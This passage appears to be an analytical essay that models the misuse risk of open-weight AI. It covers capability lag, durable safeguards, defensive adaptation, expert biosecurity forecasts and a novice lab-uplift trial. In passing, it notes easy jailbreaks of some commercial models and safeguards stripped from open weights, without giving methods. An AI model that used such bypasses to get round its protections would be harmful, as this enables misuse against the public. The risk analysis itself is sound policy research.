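If the hazard is constant, the cumulative hazard is the rate multiplied by the time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of AI catastrophe, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month. After a year the cumulative hazard is 0.12, and the probability is about 11%. When the cumulative hazard is small, the probability is close to it, so doubling the time roughly doubles the probability. As the cumulative hazard grows, the probability rises more slowly. A cumulative hazard of 1.386 gives a probability of 75%, and doubling that hazard raises the probability to only 94%.

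### A five-year example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a closed developer releases the first model at some dangerous level of capability. Its safeguards hold, so the hazard is zero until an open-weight model reaches the same level. After that, the hazard is 1% a year. The calculation covers the five years after the closed release.

With a 4-month lag, people can misuse the open weights for 4 years and 8 months of a five-year period. At a hazard of 0.01 per year, the cumulative hazard is 0.01 × 4.67, or 0.0467, which gives a probability of 4.6%. With a 10-month lag, the probability is 4.1%. Lengthening the lag from 4 to 10 months therefore reduces the risk by only about a tenth.

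A durable safeguard reduces the risk much more. If the open-weight model has a safeguard that cuts the hazard to 0.1% a year, the five-year risk with a 4-month lag is 0.5%. But if someone strips the safeguard after six months, the risk rises to 4.1%, about the same as with a 10-month lag and no safeguard.

Defences outside the model can also improve. Suppose they halve the hazard every year, starting from the closed release. At time *t* in years, the hazard after open release is then 0.01 × 2^(−t). For a lag of *L* years, the cumulative hazard is

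$$H = \frac{0.01}{\ln 2}\left(2^{-L} - 2^{-5}\right)$$

This gives a five-year risk of 1.1% for the 4-month lag and 0.8% for the 10-month lag. The table adds a case in which defences improve at the same pace but only until the open release, as if everyone stopped preparing that day:

| Assumption | 4-month lag | 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard and no new defences | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| Safeguard that lasts six months | 4.1% | 3.6% |
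| Durable safeguard | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Defences improve only until the open release | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Defences keep improving for all five years | 1.1% | 0.8% |

A longer lag reduces risk most when defenders would not otherwise have time to prepare. If nobody prepares, six extra months of lag remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, because they only shorten the exposure. If defenders prepare only during the lag, the extra six months remove 1.3 points, because the preparation also makes every later year safer.

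At a constant hazard of 1% a year, the cumulative risk over a century is about 63% with either lag, so the longer lag only postpones the harm. If defences halve the hazard every year whatever the lag, the cumulative risk never rises above about 1.1% with the shorter lag and 0.8% with the longer one. In that case, the extra six months reduce the risk by only 0.3 percentage points, but the reduction is permanent.

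### What defenders can do with the time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the lag an "adaptation buffer". Toner argues that trying to stop a dangerous ability from ever spreading won't work, because once one developer has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. Preventing misuse forever would require increasingly intrusive controls on a growing number of people. Toner instead supports delaying the spread by months or years to gain time, which is more achievable.

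Toner's suggestions for defending against hacking include helping the operators of critical infrastructure rework their security and building the best available models into defensive software. For biological threats, they include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. Most of these measures would help whichever model an attacker used.

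The preparation period can also start before the closed model is released, if people can forecast its capabilities. In the example with steadily improving defences, starting six months before the closed release cuts the risk for a 4-month lag from 1.1% to 0.8%. This is about the same reduction as lengthening the lag to 10 months, but it doesn't require delaying a model.

Defenders can also use the closed model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) suggests that frontier systems could find and fix software flaws faster than widely available systems can exploit them. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), whether this works depends partly on the size of the gap and on whether a technology favours attack or defence. If attackers have a large enough advantage in some area, even a much better model may not protect people.

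The assumption that defences halve the hazard every year is the weakest part of the example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes many resilience efforts as being at an early stage or lacking systematic evaluation, so there is little evidence for any particular rate. Gan's estimates have a similar problem, because nobody has measured how much a month of research on preventing AI systems from escaping human control reduces the hazard. In Gan's scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 75% if development proceeds at full speed and 8% under a policy of doing safety research first, but the 8% holds only if the research is at least as productive as the policy assumes.

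In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that fast progress raises risk by leaving society less time to adapt. Toner warns that several new threats could arrive at once, or that the necessary changes could take longer than the buffer lasts. For example, a four-month lag does little for a hospital that needs two years to replace old equipment.

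### Why a safer successor doesn't end the unprotected period

Suppose a second open-weight model comes out two years after the closed one, with the same capability as the first open-weight model and a durable safeguard. Anyone who wants an unprotected model can keep using the first one, so the five-year risk with a 4-month lag is still 4.6%. If every copy of the first model disappeared the day the second came out, the hazard would fall from 1% to 0.1% a year from then on, and the five-year risk would be 1.9%.

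Gan distinguishes between two sources of danger. State hazard builds up for every month that a model of a given capability is in the world, while step hazard comes from each advance to a more capable model. A pause in development stops the step hazard, but the state hazard continues. Gan applies these terms to loss of human control, but state hazard also describes the misuse of downloaded weights well. A ban on new open-weight releases would stop new models from adding to this hazard, but it would not remove the hazard from weights already released.

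The hazard from old weights can change over time. It falls as defenders repair the flaws that a model can exploit. It can rise because cheaper hardware lets more people run the model, and Toner raises the possibility that new techniques will suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. If cheaper hardware and new techniques doubled the hazard every year while defences halved it, the hazard would stay constant and the five-year risks would again be 4.6% and 4.1%.

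### Adding further levels of capability

So far the example has covered a single capability level, but closed developers keep reaching new ones. Suppose they reach a new dangerous level every year, starting at time zero, and open-weight models always follow four months later. If each level adds its own hazard to the others, the total depends on what happens to those hazards over time:

| Hazard from each capability level | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | In the long run |
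|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% a year | 12% | 40% | 87% | Approaches certainty |
| Starts at 1% a year and halves every year | 4.2% | 9.5% | 19% | Approaches certainty |
| Halves every year, and each new level starts 20% lower | 3.1% | 4.7% | 5.5% | Levels off at 5.6% |

If defences halve the hazard every year, each level contributes about 1.1% risk in total. But new levels keep arriving, and each adds another 1.1%, so the cumulative risk still approaches certainty even if defenders succeed against every level, though it takes much longer.

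The total levels off only if the danger from new levels also falls fast enough to keep the cumulative hazard finite. This could happen if defences built for one level also worked against the next. *Survival Strategies* (2008) works through a simple version in which each year's hazard is 60% of the previous year's. Surviving forever is then as likely as surviving 2.5 years at the original rate, because 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. If the hazard stayed constant, the chance of surviving forever would be zero.

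A longer lag reduces cumulative risk over many levels by more if defences improve. If defences halve each level's hazard every year, lengthening the lag from 4 to 10 months cuts the 20-year risk from 19% to 14%. If hazards stay constant, the same change cuts the risk only from 87% to 86%.

Adding the hazards from each capability level probably overstates the risk. When an attacker switches from an old model to a better one, the attack may become more dangerous, but the hazard from the new level mostly replaces the hazard from the old one. The qualitative result still holds, because even with a constant hazard from one level at a time, cumulative risk eventually approaches certainty.

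### Where real hazard rates could come from

Counting events and dividing by the time observed doesn't work for estimating the hazard of rare catastrophes. With a hazard of *h* a year, the chance of seeing no event in *T* years is e^(−hT). Three years without an event therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only hazards above about one event a year. Ruling out a hazard of 1% a year would take about 300 years without an event.

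Researchers can instead divide the path to a catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for a lone attacker or very small group that engineers a virus to start an epidemic. The model multiplies the number of people with relevant training by the share of them who could make a virus without being stopped, the share of those who would try in a given year, and the probability that an attack would become an epidemic. It estimates the number of deaths separately.

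Righetti then supposed that AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers plan. The estimated number of people who could engineer viruses rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if nobody adds further protections. The probability rises by a smaller factor than the number of people because Righetti estimates that the newly capable graduates are less likely to try than people with a doctorate in laboratory biology.

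The 1.0% estimate happens to match the invented hazard, but its 90% range is 0.15% to 13%. Over five years with a 4-month lag, those rates give a total between 0.7% and nearly 50%. An error of a few months in measuring the lag would change the total much less. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, reviewed the model. Their median estimates were somewhat lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6% a year.

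### What experts expected safeguards to achieve

The largest survey on this question is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from 2025. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. These are the median experts' answers:

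| Scenario | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with proprietary models, protection against jailbreaks and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

If AI enabled non-experts to synthesise influenza, it would add 0.95 percentage points to the baseline risk, or 0.1 points with the protections in place. These increases are close to the example's invented hazards of 1% and 0.1%. Replacing those hazards with these increases, with a 4-month lag, gives five-year risks of 4.3% and 0.5%.

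The survey doesn't show how much of the fall in estimated risk from 1.25% to 0.4% would come from keeping models closed. The experts considered closed weights and jailbreak protection together with a legal requirement for companies to screen customers and orders for synthetic DNA. Screening would also work against someone using an open-weight model, so part of the benefit might remain even if weights were public.

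There is also a reason to doubt the higher estimates. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. By the experts' own figures, that should have put the risk for 2028 at about 1.5%. Yet when the institute later surveyed a different group, the median estimate was still 0.3%. The groups and questions differed, so the surveys aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that people asked to imagine a test result may overestimate what it would mean in practice.

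### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) directly tested whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers.

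The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus commonly used as a laboratory tool. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), so the trial found no significant benefit. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55%, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

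This result is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. They also excluded some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

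The pooled data still make a very large effect in mid-2025 unlikely. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the success rate for the three core tasks together by a factor of 1.3, and probably by no more than 2.4. If the whole baseline risk of 0.3% a year came from novices and rose in proportion to their success, AI would add about 0.1 percentage points a year, or 0.4 at the upper end. With a 4-month lag, the added risk over five years would total about 0.5%, or 1.9% at the upper end, compared with 4.6% in the invented example.

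The trial used closed models, but its results are relevant to open-weight models released at about the same time. According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b was only 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's frontier closed model on questions about hands-on biology. The trial's models also ran without classifiers, which made them more like downloaded weights than a protected service. The results are harder to apply to the open-weight models of late 2026, which are much more capable.

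AI helps novices more with work they can do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, across eight sets of biology tasks. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. Together, the two studies suggest that manual laboratory work was a barrier in 2025. That barrier could weaken as people learn to use the models better, or as automated equipment takes over more of the work.

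Forecasters expected AI to have a bigger effect in the laboratory than the trial found. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. After seeing the results, the group lowered its median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

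If a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of the AI group and 5% of the other group succeeded, their median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the estimated risk. This is reasonable because the definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents, and a deliberate attack requires much more than laboratory skill.

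### Records of actual misuse

Incident records provide some evidence about more common harms. Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker lists more than 30 cases in which AI gave practical help with a real plot or attack, linked to more than 70 deaths. These figures don't separate open-weight models from closed ones. They also can't be used to estimate how many deaths AI caused, because they don't show how many of the attacks would have happened without it.

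The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that reports of criminals using AI in cyberattacks had become more frequent and detailed, but that for most risks there was still limited systematic data on how common and severe AI-related harms were. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice commit to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to its AI Office, which should improve the data.

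Even with better reporting by companies, comparisons between closed and open-weight models could be misleading. The developer of a closed model can find misuse in its logs, but developers have no logs from private copies of open-weight models. Closed models could therefore account for most reported incidents even if open-weight models caused more harm. To correct for this, investigators would have to examine attackers' computers, which they can do only in cases they discover.

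The best data on hazards and lags also cover different dangers. The hazard estimates above are for epidemics, where nobody has measured the capability lag properly, while the best lag measurements are for hacking, where none of these studies estimates a hazard. For hacking, it makes more sense to count attacks than to calculate the chance of at least one, because damaging attacks already happen often. If unprotected weights led to 100 extra attacks a year, six more months of lag would prevent about 50.

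### Whether attackers could do the same without open weights

All the examples assume that the hazard is zero until the open release, but an attacker may already be able to use a badly protected closed model. The relevant quantity is then marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the release and the risk without it. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model adds very little risk if it offers only abilities that people can already get cheaply elsewhere.

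The easy jailbreaks that FAR.AI found for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro support this objection. An attacker who can use such services may gain little from equally capable open weights, apart from privacy. The objection is weaker for frontier hacking capabilities, because the simple attacks that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards never worked on protected Claude models.

The marginal risk of an open release can also change after the release. Suppose a weakly protected closed model creates a hazard of 0.6% a year, and an equally capable open-weight model raises the total to 1% a year from the fourth month. Over five years the risk is 4.8% with the open release and 3.0% without it, so the release adds 1.8 percentage points. If the closed model's developer fixes its safeguards after one year, the five-year risk without the open release falls to 0.6%. With the release, attackers switch to the open-weight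 model and the risk stays at 4.8%, so the release adds 4.2 points. A comparison made on release day that assumed the closed model would stay weakly protected would have estimated only 1.8 points.

Closed developers don't always fix such weaknesses, and Grok became easier to break from one version to the next. The added risk of open weights therefore depends partly on how well closed developers protect their own models. Tse and colleagues likewise conclude that a comparison at release doesn't establish how much harm the release could eventually cause.

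OpenAI acknowledged in its worst-case study of gpt-oss that comparing each release only with existing models can hide a rise in total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of the same "boiling frog" effect. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a related problem, in which each company takes more risk because it expects its competitors to do so. Two developers could each justify a release by arguing that the other was about to publish something similar, and both would be wrong if neither would otherwise have gone first.

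Even if one company has weaker safeguards, others may still add to total risk by weakening theirs. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that total risk stays the same only under certain conditions. For example, accidents such as bad health advice are likely to increase with the number of users, whatever other companies do.

### How much defenders gain from open weights

Open weights also help people prevent attacks, which could offset some or all of the added risk. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself in July 2026, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, according to The Next Web. He pointed out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware group can.

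The share of attacks that defenders must prevent to offset those a model enables depends on how many attacks already happen. Suppose there are 100 damaging cyberattacks a year and an open-weight model would enable 20 more. Defenders using the model would have to prevent a sixth of the 120 attacks to keep the total from rising. That seems possible if the model finds flaws in software that many organisations use.

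The same calculation is much less favourable in biology, where the baseline risk is low. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that AI that enabled half of non-experts to make influenza would raise the annual risk from 0.3% to 1.25%. Defences would have to cut the higher figure by 76% to cancel out the increase. The experts expected closed models, jailbreak protection and DNA screening together to cut it by 68%.

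Defensive use is therefore a better argument for releasing models with hacking skills than for releasing models that could help people make a pathogen. Even for hacking, the benefit should be measured against the closed models defenders can already use. It is greatest for organisations that can't afford those models, can't send them sensitive data, or need help with legitimate security work that those models refuse to do. Vetted access programmes could meet part of that need without a public release, but only for defenders who know about them and qualify.
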